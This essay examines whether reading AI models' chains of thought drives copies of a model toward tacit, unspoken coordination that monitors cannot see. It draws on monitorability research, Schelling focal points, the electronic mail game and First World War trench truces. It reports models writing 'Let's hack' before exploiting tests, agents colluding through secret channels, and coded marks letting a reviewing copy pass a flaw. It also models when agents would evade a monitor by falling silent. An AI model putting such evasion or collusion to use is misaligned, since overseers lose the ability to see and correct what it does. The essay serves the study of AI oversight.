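# Does monitoring AI reasoning push coordination into unspoken shared expectations?

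## The claim, and the ideas it rests on

Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading the text that an AI model writes for itself while it works, in order to catch misbehaviour. AI developers rely on it, and because they now run many models side by side, they also look for models working together against the rules. Monitoring might lead models to stop writing joint plans down and instead act on expectations they already share, which would leave nothing in the text to find. Evidence on whether this happens comes from both AI systems and soldiers, companies and protesters who could not speak freely.

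### Why developers read what models write

A language model computes in steps, and it can make only limited progress on a hard problem in a single step. To get further, it writes out an intermediate result, reads it back as input, and continues from there. These written results are its chain of thought, which *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares to the working someone jots down in a maths problem. Reasoning models are models trained to write a long chain of thought before they act or answer.

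The notes can be surprisingly frank because the training of reasoning models usually rewards the final answer and not the notes that lead up to it, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The notes can therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. Some models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes reading the notes as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. Developers typically have one advanced AI agent review another's actions and reasoning text, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

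Monitoring here means reading what a model writes without using the result to train it. Training pressure means that developers reward or penalise a model for what it did or wrote, which changes its later behaviour. Monitoring alone doesn't change the model's weights (the learned numbers that fix how it responds), so the model can react to the reader only if its instructions or earlier training contain the information that somebody reads the text. But if developers penalise notes of a certain kind in training, the model comes to write fewer of them, whether or not it represents that it is being watched.

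### A worry about single models

The main source of the worry that this kind of monitoring is fragile is a position paper by Korbak and colleagues, with about forty authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They give two reasons why the notes are informative. The first, necessity, is that on hard enough tasks a model cannot do all the work in its activations (the numbers inside the network while it computes), so some of the reasoning has to pass through the text. The second, propensity, is that models tend to think out loud even when they don't need to.

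Either can weaken. More training on results alone might let the notes drift away from legible English. Developers might grade the notes directly to make them shorter or less offensive, which would make them a worse record of how the model decides. Training on final answers can also change the notes, because the same weights produce both. New architectures might let models reason at length without writing at all. Korbak and colleagues leave it as an open research question whether a model that knows about the monitor would hide its reasoning on purpose.

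All of this concerns the text of single models. The paper contributes one part of the argument, that this text can stop reflecting what a model is doing. It does not claim that monitoring pushes groups of models into silent coordination, and citing it for that claim would be a mistake.

That ingredient has since become more plausible. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it works as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties behind it are weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI's model Astra became the best-known example in September 2026. Hashim relays a report that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do more of its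 thinking before it writes anything. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. But OpenAI's safety document for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports lower chain-of-thought monitorability than in earlier models.

These changes can all be explained without monitoring. Architecture and scale alone can make a chain of thought less revealing, so such a decline is weak evidence that models are trying to evade monitoring.

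### Coordinating with and without messages

Developers now run hundreds or thousands of copies of one model at once (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, *More than Independent*, 2026). The copies have the same weights but separate conversations. They can work together in three ways.

In explicit coordination, agents agree on a plan by stating it in messages to each other. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) gives a clear example. Two AI players in a bluffing game had a secret channel, and across 31 games they sent 1,869 messages through it to work out their pacts. Anyone with access to the channel could have read the messages.

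Coded coordination also uses signals, but their meaning is hidden from others. For example, a copy writing software might leave a harmless-looking mark that another copy, reviewing the work, treats as a cue to let a flaw through. The copies still exchange a signal, and an observer who suspected the mark could look for it.

In tacit coordination, agents match their actions without exchanging messages, because they expect the same thing of each other. In the standard example, from the economist Thomas Schelling, two people have to meet in New York on a given day. They haven't been told where or at what hour, have no earlier understanding, and cannot contact each other. Schelling put this problem to an informal sample of people. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them chose noon (Schelling 1980, *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in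 1960).

The booth is no better for meeting than many other places in the city, but it works because each person can guess that the other will think of it, and will guess that they will think of it too. Game theorists call the endless version of this guessing common knowledge. A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that people or models pick because each expects the others to pick it. Salience is the quality that makes one option stand out from the rest, and it comes partly from being unusual or the only one of its kind. Schelling asked people to choose a meeting place on a map with one house and many crossroads. The eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

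Salience also depends on who is choosing. Schelling explained the Grand Central result in an interview (Steelman 2005, *Thomas Schelling*). Many of his respondents in the 1950s were students at single-sex colleges in New England. They met their dates in New York, and their trains all came in to Grand Central. By 2005, students almost never gave that answer. An option can also gain salience from precedent, when others have visibly chosen it before.

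These distinctions line up fairly well with the ways monitoring can fail. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three: the chain of thought lacks the relevant information, contains it in a form that readers cannot easily understand, or states it clearly but the monitor still gets it wrong. Coded coordination is a problem of understanding. Tacit coordination can be a problem of missing information, which a better reader cannot fix. But a model may well write in its notes that the other copies will probably choose the obvious option, which gives the monitor evidence even though the agents have exchanged no messages.

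Real cases also mix the types. Tan and colleagues built a game in which copies of a model could pass quiz answers through a shared wiki with no search function and no list of pages. The copies had to choose the same page title without talking, which is tacit coordination, but the answer they left under that title was an ordinary written message.

### The claim in four steps

Put as a chain, the claim about monitoring and groups runs as follows.

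1. The agents have a reason to coordinate against the rules.
2. They know, or have learned in training, that somebody reads or punishes the text.
3. They can coordinate without text.
4. They therefore do so, and a reader of the text sees nothing.

Each step can fail while the others hold. Agents may lack a reason to coordinate. In the quiz game, Tan and colleagues found that copies of two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, rarely used the wiki and essentially never shared answers, even when no rule forbade it. Agents may also have a reason to coordinate but not know they are being monitored, in which case their plan appears in the text and the monitor catches it.

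The ability to coordinate without text is harder to judge because it depends so much on the task. Picking the obvious meeting place takes hardly any reasoning, so the argument from necessity gives little protection there. Korbak and colleagues accept that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. But a long operation with a division of labour has no single version that stands out, and each agent would probably have to work through its part in writing. Models may also be bad at keeping a plan out of their written reasoning, even when they have a motive to. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, reports low chain-of-thought controllability across leading models, meaning they were poor at shaping their written reasoning on request while still doing the task. This obstacle may not last. By November, Pachocki and colleagues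 (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, had found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on model-generated data can both increase controllability.

The last step combines two claims. The first, marked by "therefore", is that being read causes agents to coordinate silently, but they might do so for reasons unrelated to the reader. The second is that this coordination goes unseen. Someone who reads only the text sees nothing, but agents that match their actions still act, and monitors commonly review actions as well as reasoning.

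The practical consequences depend on which part of the argument is wrong. If agents have no reason to coordinate, there is nothing to worry about. If they don't know their reasoning is being read, monitoring works for as long as that stays true. But if the only error is the claim that monitoring causes silent coordination, then the coordination is happening anyway, and a developer who stopped monitoring to prevent it would lose access to the agents' reasoning and gain nothing.

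### Three rival expectations

The claim rests on **displacement**, the expectation that pressure on what AI systems write will lead them to coordinate without writing it down. The best reason to expect this is that the pressure acts on the wording and doesn't change the motive to coordinate. Under training pressure, displacement would not require the systems to decide anything. If training rewards the result of a joint plan and penalises any text that states the plan, behaviour that achieves the result without stating the plan earns the most reward, and training strengthens it.

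Schelling's experiments show that people can coordinate with very little communication. In one, two players had to name the same letter out of five, and each knew only their own prizes. One player proposed R, and an official then cut off all communication before the other could reply. Five of the eight proposers chose R, as did eight of the nine people who received the proposal.

**Suppression** is the prediction that monitoring mostly reduces coordination, because silence is a poor substitute for speech. Schelling's work also supports this prediction. He wrote that choices that cannot bring people's expectations together "are not really 'available' without communication." For example, two parachutists who land close together, far from the only house on the map, will both walk all the way to the house because they have no way to arrange anything better.

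We can roughly estimate the loss from his counts. If a share *p* of people choose heads and the rest choose tails, two people picked at random will match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². When both players simply wanted to match, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails, so a pair would match about 76% of the time, compared with 50% if they tossed coins. Schelling then changed the prizes so that one side gained more from heads and the other more from tails. Heads was chosen by 16 of 22 players on one side and 15 of 22 on the other, so a pair with one player from each side would match about 58% of the time. Two people who could talk would almost always match. The samples were small and informal, so I would not rely on the exact figures.

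Missing the focal point altogether is worse. In another of his problems, two commanders had to draw the same boundary on a map without consulting each other. Most people drew it along the river. The other fifteen drew fourteen different lines, and 55 of the 56 possible pairings across the two sides ended in a clash.

**Independence** is the expectation that copies of one model choose alike whether or not anyone watches. The best reason to expect this is what the copies have in common. Schelling told Steelman about a road trip with two friends. They wondered where to meet if they got separated in a strange city, thought about it separately for an afternoon, and all chose the main post office. Before leaving home, each had given his mother a list of cities where he would look for mail, which would be waiting at the post office. That bit of shared history was enough for them to agree. Copies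 of a model share their weights and often most of their instructions, so the same options stand out to each copy before it has seen what another did. Tan and colleagues call this default salience. In their game, copies of one small model, Qwen3-8B, chose page titles, and 51% of those titles simply repeated the question's wording.

Some of this may not be coordination. Two copies can write the same title because each is guessing what the other will write, or because the model produces that title by default, without considering another copy. Only the first is tacit coordination in Schelling's sense. Tan and colleagues do not separate the two cases, which look identical from outside.

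The three expectations can also be partly true together. Suppose that without monitoring, agents coordinate successfully 100 times, 90 in words and 10 tacitly. With monitoring, they succeed 30 times, 5 in words and 25 tacitly. The total has fallen by 70, which is suppression, and tacit coordination has risen by 15, which is displacement. The other 10 tacit successes were there before monitoring. Somebody who saw only the monitored agents would count 25 tacit successes and might attribute all of them to monitoring.

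### What to ask of each case

The same three questions apply to every case, human or artificial. The first is whether coordination moved out of words. Answering it requires measuring silent coordination before and after; a drop in incriminating messages is not enough. The second is whether coordination shrank, which depends on the total across all channels, including those nobody was reading. The third is whether it would have happened anyway. Answering that requires a comparison with similar agents who had the same reasons to coordinate but had no one watching or punishing what they said.

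## Why coordination needs common knowledge, and what being watched does to it

Agents who cannot talk can coordinate only if each can count on what the other will do. Theorists have worked out fairly precisely what this requires, and psychologists have tested how close people come to it. Their results suggest when watched agents will keep coordinating without talking about it and when they will give up coordinating.

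### From focal points to common knowledge

Schelling's focal points work because people guess at each other's guesses. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis examined how such guesses become habits. One of his examples came from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone service used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, both found the line busy, and if both waited, they stayed disconnected. Residents came to expect the original caller to ring back, though the reverse would have worked just as well. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it. Another regularity could have worked instead, and all of this is common knowledge among them. Precedent keeps the convention going because the solution people used last time stands out the next time. A monitor who starts reading after a convention has formed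 may find no messages about it, because nobody needs to send any.

The economist Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) gave a compact definition of common knowledge that doesn't require checking an endless list of "she knows that he knows". Informally, an event is self-evident to a group if it cannot happen without everyone in the group knowing that it has happened. A fact is common knowledge when a self-evident event has occurred that guarantees it, and every item on the endless list then follows. If a car crashes in front of two neighbours gardening side by side, each sees the crash and sees the other seeing it. A fact can be obvious to everyone without being common knowledge. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) gives the example of residents who peer through their curtains at vandalism in the courtyard.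 They all know about it, but none knows that the others do.

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argued that public ceremonies exist partly to produce self-evident events. People at a coronation see the new king and see thousands of others seeing him. Chwe applied the same idea to advertising. A computer that is incompatible with its rivals is worth buying only if other people buy it too, and a Super Bowl advertisement lets each viewer know that millions of others have just heard of the computer.

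A group hiding from a monitor has trouble creating common knowledge this way, because the monitor also sees public announcements. Unless its members find a channel that all of them can see but the monitor can't, they have to pass private messages from one to the next, which is a surprisingly poor substitute for a public announcement.

### The electronic mail game

The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed this in 1989 with a game about two people and an unreliable mail system. The version here follows *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), with names added. Ana and Ben each choose between a safe action, A, and a joint venture, B. On ordinary days the venture is a bad idea and both do best by choosing A. On some days there is an opportunity:

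- If both choose B, each gains M.
- If only one chooses B, that person loses L and the other gets nothing.
- If both choose A, neither gains or loses.

A player who ventures alone loses L, which is more than the M a player gains when both succeed together. Ordinary days are slightly more common, with a probability of 0.51 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.

Only Ana can see what kind of day it is. If there is an opportunity, her computer automatically sends Ben a message. Ben's computer confirms it, Ana's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance *e* of disappearing, here 0.1, and the exchange stops when one does. Each player sees only how many messages their own computer has sent.

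1. On an ordinary day Ana's computer sends nothing, and she chooses A.
2. Suppose Ben has received nothing. Either it is an ordinary day (probability 0.51), or there is an opportunity and the first message disappeared (0.49 × 0.1 = 0.049). An ordinary day is therefore about 91% likely, and Ben chooses A.
3. Suppose Ana knows there is an opportunity, and her computer has sent one message without getting an answer. Either her message disappeared, with probability *e*, or it arrived and Ben's reply disappeared, with probability (1 − *e*)*e*. The chance that it was her own message is *e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*e*), which simplifies to 1/(2 − *e*), or 0.526. In that case Ben has received nothing and will choose A. If Ana chooses B, she loses L with probability 0.526 and gains M with probability 0.474 at best. Since L is larger than M, she expects to lose, so she chooses A.
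4. Suppose Ben has received one message and his computer has replied, but no confirmation has come. The same calculation gives a 0.526 chance that his reply disappeared. Ana would then be in the position just described and would choose A, so Ben chooses A as well.

The same argument applies to every later message. If M is 10 and L is 15, the expected payoff from venturing is 0.474 × 10 − 0.526 × 15, or about −3.2, at every stage after the first message. On roughly one opportunity in eight, at least twenty messages get through. Both players then know about the opportunity, know that the other knows, and so on through about twenty layers, but they still stay at home. If the opportunity were common knowledge, they could both choose B and get 10 each.

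Making the mail system more reliable doesn't help, because as *e* shrinks, 1/(2 − *e*) falls towards one half but never reaches it. An unanswered message is therefore always more likely to have been lost than to have arrived. *Faulty Communication*, a later study of variations on the game, reports that more realistic timing and additional players don't help either. Computer scientists had already found the same obstacle in the problem of two generals who must attack together but can communicate only by messengers who may not arrive. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* restates Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses's 1990 theorem that in any system that guarantees a coordinated attack, the attack is common knowledge among the generals whenever it happens.

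### Good enough agreement

People do arrange lunch by email, so some assumption in this argument must be too strict. It may be the assumption that the computers send the messages automatically. In *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, Binmore and Samuelson (2001) let players decide whether to send a message, and sending one lowers the sender's payoff. The players can then settle into a pattern in which one of them sends a single message and both act on it if it arrives. They can also settle into ignoring messages altogether, so the change makes coordination possible but doesn't ensure it.

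Monderer and Samet (1989) offered a more general solution in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, replacing certainty with a probability, *p*. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone thinks it is at least *p* likely, everyone thinks it is at least *p* likely that everyone thinks so, and so on without end.

How high *p* has to be depends on the stakes. A player who ventures gains M if the other does too and loses L otherwise, so venturing is worthwhile when *p* is greater than L/(L + M). With M at 10 and L at 15, the threshold is 0.6. In the mail game, a player whose last message went unanswered puts the chance that it arrived at only 0.474. Exchanging more messages gives the players more layers of knowledge, but the opportunity is never common *p*-belief for any *p* above 0.474.

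Suppose a loudspeaker replaces the mail, and each player who hears it thinks there is a 95% chance that the other heard it too. The opportunity is then common 0.95-belief. If both plan to venture when they hear the announcement, venturing is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 15, or 8.75. One fairly reliable public signal therefore lets them coordinate when twenty private messages could not. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* similarly adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, which lets them coordinate as long as messages fail rarely enough.

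Reducing the loss from failure also works, even with the original mail system. If L is 5 instead of 15, the threshold drops to one third, which is below 0.474. Ana can then venture on every opportunity and Ben whenever he has received a message, and they succeed on 90% of opportunities. With these numbers, coordination unravels only if L is above 9, so the result of the mail game depends as much on the loss from failing alone as on bad communication.

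These results put some limits on what a monitor can achieve by closing a channel. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) studies games in which each player decides when to attack, and both lose if one attacks and the other does not follow soon enough. It describes the players' behavior in terms of what they know about each other, regardless of the technology they used to learn it. If agents already share the relevant knowledge, for instance from a precedent, closing the channel does not remove it.

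### What people do in practice

*The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people treat common knowledge as distinct from other kinds of knowledge. In one experiment, participants played a baker who could work alone for a safe income or make buns for a butcher's hot dogs. Hot dogs paid more on some days, but only if the butcher made them too. Participants learned the day's price from a private message, from messages that also told them something about what the butcher knew, or from a loudspeaker that both could hear. About 10% tried to coordinate after a private message, just under half when they also knew something about the butcher's knowledge, and about 90% when the loudspeaker made the price common knowledge, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*.

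People evidently care a great deal whether information is public. But nearly half of them took a chance without common knowledge, and under some conditions this works out badly. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, ran a game with 802 people that has the same structure as the mail game, but with no messages. Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. They want to have coffee together in the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go straight to the office. Going to the canteen alone carries a large penalty.

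Someone who arrives at 8:50 has a colleague who arrived at 8:40 or will arrive at 9:00. A colleague who arrives at 9:00 will go to the office, so the canteen is too risky. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both of them will be there before 9:00, but the colleague may arrive at 8:50 and go to the office for the reason just given. The same argument applies to each earlier arrival time, so the office is always the safe choice.

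Participants mostly didn't play this way. They kept trying to meet in the canteen even with very few layers of shared knowledge, although the penalty for a mismatch could be up to 921 times the deduction for successfully meeting there. Bolander and colleagues think that a few layers of shared knowledge feel the same as common knowledge to the person who has them. The Danish students didn't play for money, which may have made them bolder, but the 680 online participants could lose part of a $10 bonus.

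De Freitas and colleagues studied the beliefs behind such choices. They gave 60 people short stories about two characters, Edward and Sally, and asked how sure they were that Edward had various thoughts about what Sally knew. When both characters saw an event together, participants were 87.7% sure that Edward knew about it. They were still 72.5% sure of a thought with six layers of knowing about knowing. Nobody can hold many more layers than that in mind, so the researchers also showed participants a sentence with eighteen layers and asked whether the belief was justified anyway. For public events, 63.3% said yes. When only one character knew that the other knew, 23.3% said yes, though the correct answer was no. The gap was wider in a second study that used animated videos, at 89.5% against 17.5%.

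So people seem to use a shortcut. When they notice that something happened in the open, they take the layers of belief as given, and sometimes they do the same for things that did not happen in the open. Two of the three researchers made this mistake themselves. They designed part of the study assuming that one-sided knowledge supported two layers of belief, until the third noticed the error.

Steven Pinker, who worked on both sets of experiments, extended the idea to money, power and manners in his 2025 book *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...*. Next Big Idea Club's *From Game Theory to Gossip* retells one of his examples, in which a child points out that the emperor has no clothes. After the child speaks, everyone knows that everyone else has noticed, even though the crowd has learned nothing new about the emperor. A review in The Sunday Times (2025) complained that the book leaves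 the nature of common knowledge "impressionistic". Judging by the experiments, people's perception of common knowledge seems impressionistic too.

The same psychology explains why people hint. De Freitas and colleagues, citing earlier work by Pinker, note that observers are more willing to credit two people with many layers of knowledge about what the other knows when one makes a delicate proposal bluntly than when one strongly implies it. A hint leaves room for denial because it avoids common knowledge. An agent under surveillance can use that room, but a hint that leaves the monitor in doubt may leave the agent's partner in doubt too.

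### How well silent matching works

Without even a hint, coordination depends on whether some option stands out to both sides. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, asked one group of students to answer questions however they liked, and another group to try to give the same answer as a partner they could not contact. When asked to name any number, the first group most often chose 7, at 11%, while 40% of the second group chose 1. When asked for a boy's name, 9% of the first group and 50% of the second chose John. The most common colour was blue in the first group (39%) and red in the second (59%).

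The change between the groups shows that people do more than give their own favourite and hope. Comparing the groups also lets researchers separate coordination from similarity. If the answers stay the same when people have no reason to match, the matching is little evidence of shared expectations. Even a popular answer can leave most pairs unmatched. If half of the people write John, two people picked at random will both write John only about a quarter of the time, though matches on other names would add a little.

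People also use different rules to find the option that stands out. Mehta and her colleagues distinguished primary salience, when an option comes to mind, from secondary salience, when someone picks an option because they think it probably came to the other person's mind. People can also use team reasoning, which means looking for a rule that would work if everyone followed it, such as choosing the odd one out.

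These rules can conflict. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, offered students $5 for choosing the same one of three options as another person. When the options were two little-known American presidents, James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64% chose Tianjin. When Abraham Lincoln and George Washington replaced those presidents, only 22% chose Tianjin, and the rest split between the two famous men. Pairs would have matched 47% of the time in the first version and 34% in the second, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The students could see that Tianjin was the odd one out. When another group had to pick the option that was different from the others in the set with the famous presidents, 80% chose Tianjin. The students trying to match either didn't think of using this difference to coordinate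 or didn't trust the other person to use it.

Different groups may favour different rules for choosing. In an earlier experiment that Gneezy and Rottenstreich discuss, 44% of Dutch participants chose Mannheim, the only city on a list of five that wasn't a capital. English participants had a similar list with Calais as the odd one out, but 61% chose Paris. Each group coordinated reasonably well on its own, though a Dutch player with an English partner might have struggled.

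All of these players wanted the same thing. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested what happens when players' interests differ slightly. Two players each chose X or Y and received money only if they matched. When both options paid each player $5, 76% chose X, enough for pairs to match 64% of the time. Another version paid one player $5 and the other $6 if they matched on X, and the reverse if they matched on Y. Most players chose the option that favoured themselves, so the expected matching rate fell to 46%, which is worse than tossing coins. When the difference was only ten cents, most players chose the option that favoured their partner, apparently out of politeness, and the rate fell to 38%.

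Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger stakes improved matching when payoffs were equal, but the matching rate stayed about the same when payoffs were unequal. A group with a lot to gain from silent coordination may therefore still fail at it if its members disagree even slightly about which outcome they prefer.

### Talking, silence and stopping

A small model with invented numbers combines these ideas. Two agents gain 10 if they match. They match 95% of the time if they talk and 30% of the time if they stay silent. If they talk, a monitor catches them with probability *d*, in which case they lose 20 but keep any gain from matching. They can also do nothing and get 0.

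Suppose first that a mismatch carries no penalty. Talking is worth 9.5 − 20*d*, and silence is worth 3, so the agents talk as long as *d* is below 0.325. Above that they fall silent, and their success rate drops from 95% to 30%. Monitoring here causes both displacement, because silent attempts replace talk, and suppression, because the total success rate falls by 65 percentage points. Raising *d* further has no effect, because the agents have already stopped talking.

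Now suppose the agents lose 5 when they mismatch. Talking is worth slightly less than before, 9.25 − 20*d*, because even agents who talk fail 5% of the time. Silence fails 70% of the time, so it is worth 3 − 3.5, or −0.5, and the agents would rather do nothing than try silently. They keep talking until *d* is about 0.46, so the monitor has to be better than before to have any effect, but past that point they stop trying to coordinate altogether.

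| Cost of a mismatch | Value of a silent attempt | Agents talk until *d* reaches | What they do beyond that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.325 | Try silently and match 30% of the time |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.39 | Try silently and match 30% of the time |
| 5 | −0.5 | about 0.46 | Stop |

The switch from silence to stopping comes when the loss from a mismatch reaches about 4.3. As in the mail game, acting without a word is worthwhile only if the chance of a match is greater than L/(L + M), where L is the loss from a mismatch and M is the gain from a match. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 5, that threshold is 33%, just above the chance of a match under silence here.

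Whether monitoring pushes coordination into unspoken expectations therefore depends heavily on how much agents lose when an attempt fails. Agents that lose nothing by failing and trying again have every reason to continue silently when a monitor starts reading. If acting alone would leave one of them exposed, like a general who attacks without his ally, they have good reason to stop. But people in the canteen experiment kept trying even when failure meant a large loss, which is a reason not to rely on this too much. Such attempts would at least tend to produce visible failures.

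The model also assumes that the monitor catches agents only when they talk. If it also checks actions and catches 15% of silent attempts, with the same penalty of 20, silence loses all its value even when a mismatch causes no loss.

Monitoring alone can have these effects only if the agents have some idea of *d*. Under training pressure they don't need one, because silence earns more reward under the same conditions.

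Monitoring usually comes with rules, and a publicly known rule can become a focal point. Drivers keep to the right partly because traffic law lets everyone know what everyone else will do. A rule against some behaviour can have the same effect by accident. If a company announces that it will review every payment above $1,000, $1,000 becomes the obvious amount for people who want to match without talking. Firms may similarly match their prices at a legal price ceiling.

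Suppose such a rule raised the silent matching rate in the model from 30% to 60%. With a mismatch penalty of 5, a silent attempt would be worth 4 instead of −0.5. The agents would stop talking once *d* passed about 0.26, but they would then coordinate silently instead of giving up. Copies of one model may have a high matching rate even without a rule. A monitor could keep the rule secret to avoid creating the focal point, but agents who don't know that talking is risky have no reason to stop.

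## Truces in the trenches, 1914–1918

In the First World War, infantry on the Western Front often avoided killing the men opposite them, against orders and usually without a spoken agreement. The British sociologist Tony Ashworth described this "live and let live" system in a 1968 article and his book *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980). *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, made it famous as an example of cooperation between enemies. At first sight, it looks like a clear case of displacement, in which commanders stopped soldiers from making truces openly and the soldiers continued them without words.

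### Open truces and the order to stop

The war began in August 1914 with fast-moving and very bloody fighting. By the autumn the armies had dug in, often within a few hundred yards of each other, and the same units stayed opposite one another for long periods. In November a British non-commissioned officer noticed that the nights went quiet when the rations came up, and supposed the Germans were fetching theirs at the same hour. After a couple of nights the British ration parties were laughing and talking on their way back.

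At Christmas, British and German soldiers met between the lines in many places, traded cigarettes and food, and buried their dead. In the following months, units sometimes arranged truces by shouting or signalling. In one section, both sides set aside 8 to 9 in the morning for "private business", and snipers did not fire at places marked with a flag.

Commanders could easily stop such arrangements. Axelrod reports that they issued orders against fraternising, court-martialled several soldiers and punished whole battalions, after which verbal truces became rare. But Crocker (2016), in *The Christmas Truce*, a dissertation that draws on soldiers' letters and official war diaries, found that the army punished nobody for taking part in the Christmas truce of 1914. The court martial of Ian Colquhoun, which popular accounts often mention, followed a truce at Christmas 1915. Many officers in 1914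 did not mind the truce. One lieutenant-colonel wrote to his wife that he had no objection to it lasting past New Year, and a veteran recalled that his brigade encouraged it because the men could work on their trenches without machine-gun fire.

### Quiet without an agreement

Soldiers could often work out what the enemy wanted from what they wanted themselves. In the summer of 1915 one soldier observed that the road behind the German trenches must be crowded with ration wagons and would be "child's play" to shell. But the Germans could do the same to the British, so on the whole neither side did.

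Mealtimes made good focal points because both armies had to eat. Bad weather did too, because heavy rain made attacks nearly impossible. When the rain cleared, troops sometimes continued to hold their fire, with the quiet days as precedent. Units lengthened a quiet hour or copied an arrangement from the next sector. These small steps limited the damage if the other side did not respond.

Headquarters expected to hear fighting, so soldiers kept up fire that was regular, badly aimed or both. A German soldier remembered a British "evening gun" that fired at seven o'clock and hit the same spot so reliably that some men crawled out beforehand to watch the shell burst. Elsewhere on the front, a British colonel learned the German gunners' timetable within a day or two and walked towards places under fire, knowing that the shelling would stop before he arrived. Visiting staff officers thought he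 was taking big risks.

Each side could learn a routine like this just by watching. A shell bursting in the open is also a fairly public event, and the players in the electronic mail game never had one.

In a 1968 article quoted at length in *Why Blackadder Goes Forth could have been a lot funnier* (2013), Ashworth calls the understanding "tacit and covert", but also describes the routine firing as "a means of indirect communication between antagonists". Leaving the ration road alone was tacit coordination, but the evening gun was closer to a coded message, because the enemy understood it and headquarters did not.

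### Keeping the peace

A truce lasted only while both sides believed that breaking it would bring damaging retaliation. German snipers fired at spots on cottage walls until they cut a hole, which showed the British how well they could shoot. When one side went too far, the other commonly hit back two or three times as hard. A British officer wrote that his men never used rifle grenades unless the Germans became particularly noisy, because three came back for every one they fired. Such exchanges usually died down, partly because many shots missed and partly because the side that started it could choose not to escalate.

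Troop rotation could have ended these truces, because a battalion could have attacked on its last night and left its replacements to face the retaliation. But battalions changed places about every eight days with others billeted behind the line, so the attackers would soon have been back in the same trenches. Departing soldiers also explained the local understanding to the new arrivals, sometimes saying only that the Germans would leave them alone if they left the Germans alone. Soldiers on the same side therefore talked about an arrangement that was unspoken between enemies, and a commander who overheard the handover could have learned a lot about it.

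The artillery had less reason to cooperate because it was harder for the enemy to hit. Infantrymen gave artillery observers food and asked them not to start trouble. *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* (Northcott and Alexandrova, 2015), drawing on Ashworth, describes a rougher method they also used. If German guns shelled the British infantry, the infantry got British guns to shell the German infantry, who would then press their own gunners to stop.

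Soldiers sometimes had to speak to maintain a truce. After a German salvo landed during one friendly encounter, a soldier from a Saxon unit climbed onto his parapet and shouted an apology, blaming "that damned Prussian artillery". He probably could not have explained this without words.

### Was it a prisoner's dilemma?

Axelrod explained the truces with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both are selfish than if both cooperate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quiet day is worth 3 points to each unit and a day of mutual shooting is worth 1. A unit that shoots at an enemy who holds fire gets 5, and the enemy gets 0. On any single day, a unit does better by shooting, because it gets 5 instead of 3 against a peaceful enemy and 1 instead of 0 against a hostile one.

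Repetition changes the calculation, because a unit that breaks the truce gains 2 on the first day but loses 2 on every later day if the shooting then continues. It therefore ends up worse off if it expects to stay for more than one further day. This would explain why truces flourished in trench warfare, where the same units met repeatedly, and not in wars of movement. This reasoning also fits tit for tat, the strategy that won Axelrod's computer tournaments, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

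In *Methodology as ideology*, the statistician Andrew Gelman argues that soldiers on the Western Front were not generally in a prisoner's dilemma, because holding fire reduced their own immediate risk. In the example above, the payoff for shooting at a peaceful enemy might be 2 rather than 5, so nobody would be tempted to break the truce. Joanne Gowa had criticised Axelrod's reading in a 1986 review, as Gelman acknowledged in a 2010 blog post, *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years*. A reader replied there that the soldiers played the game over months or years, which was Axelrod's main point. But repetition is needed to explain restraint only if shooting was tempting. Axelrod's own chapter gives a better answer, that weakening the enemy would help a unit survive if commanders later ordered a major battle. That seems a plausible motive for a battalion, but probably a weak one for a private who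 would immediately face return fire.

If Gelman is right in the strongest sense, and holding fire was best whatever the enemy did, then each side had its own reason to stop shooting and didn't need shared expectations. The soldiers' behaviour suggests that expectations also mattered. They displayed their marksmanship and punished breaches, which makes sense if they thought the enemy's restraint depended on their own actions.

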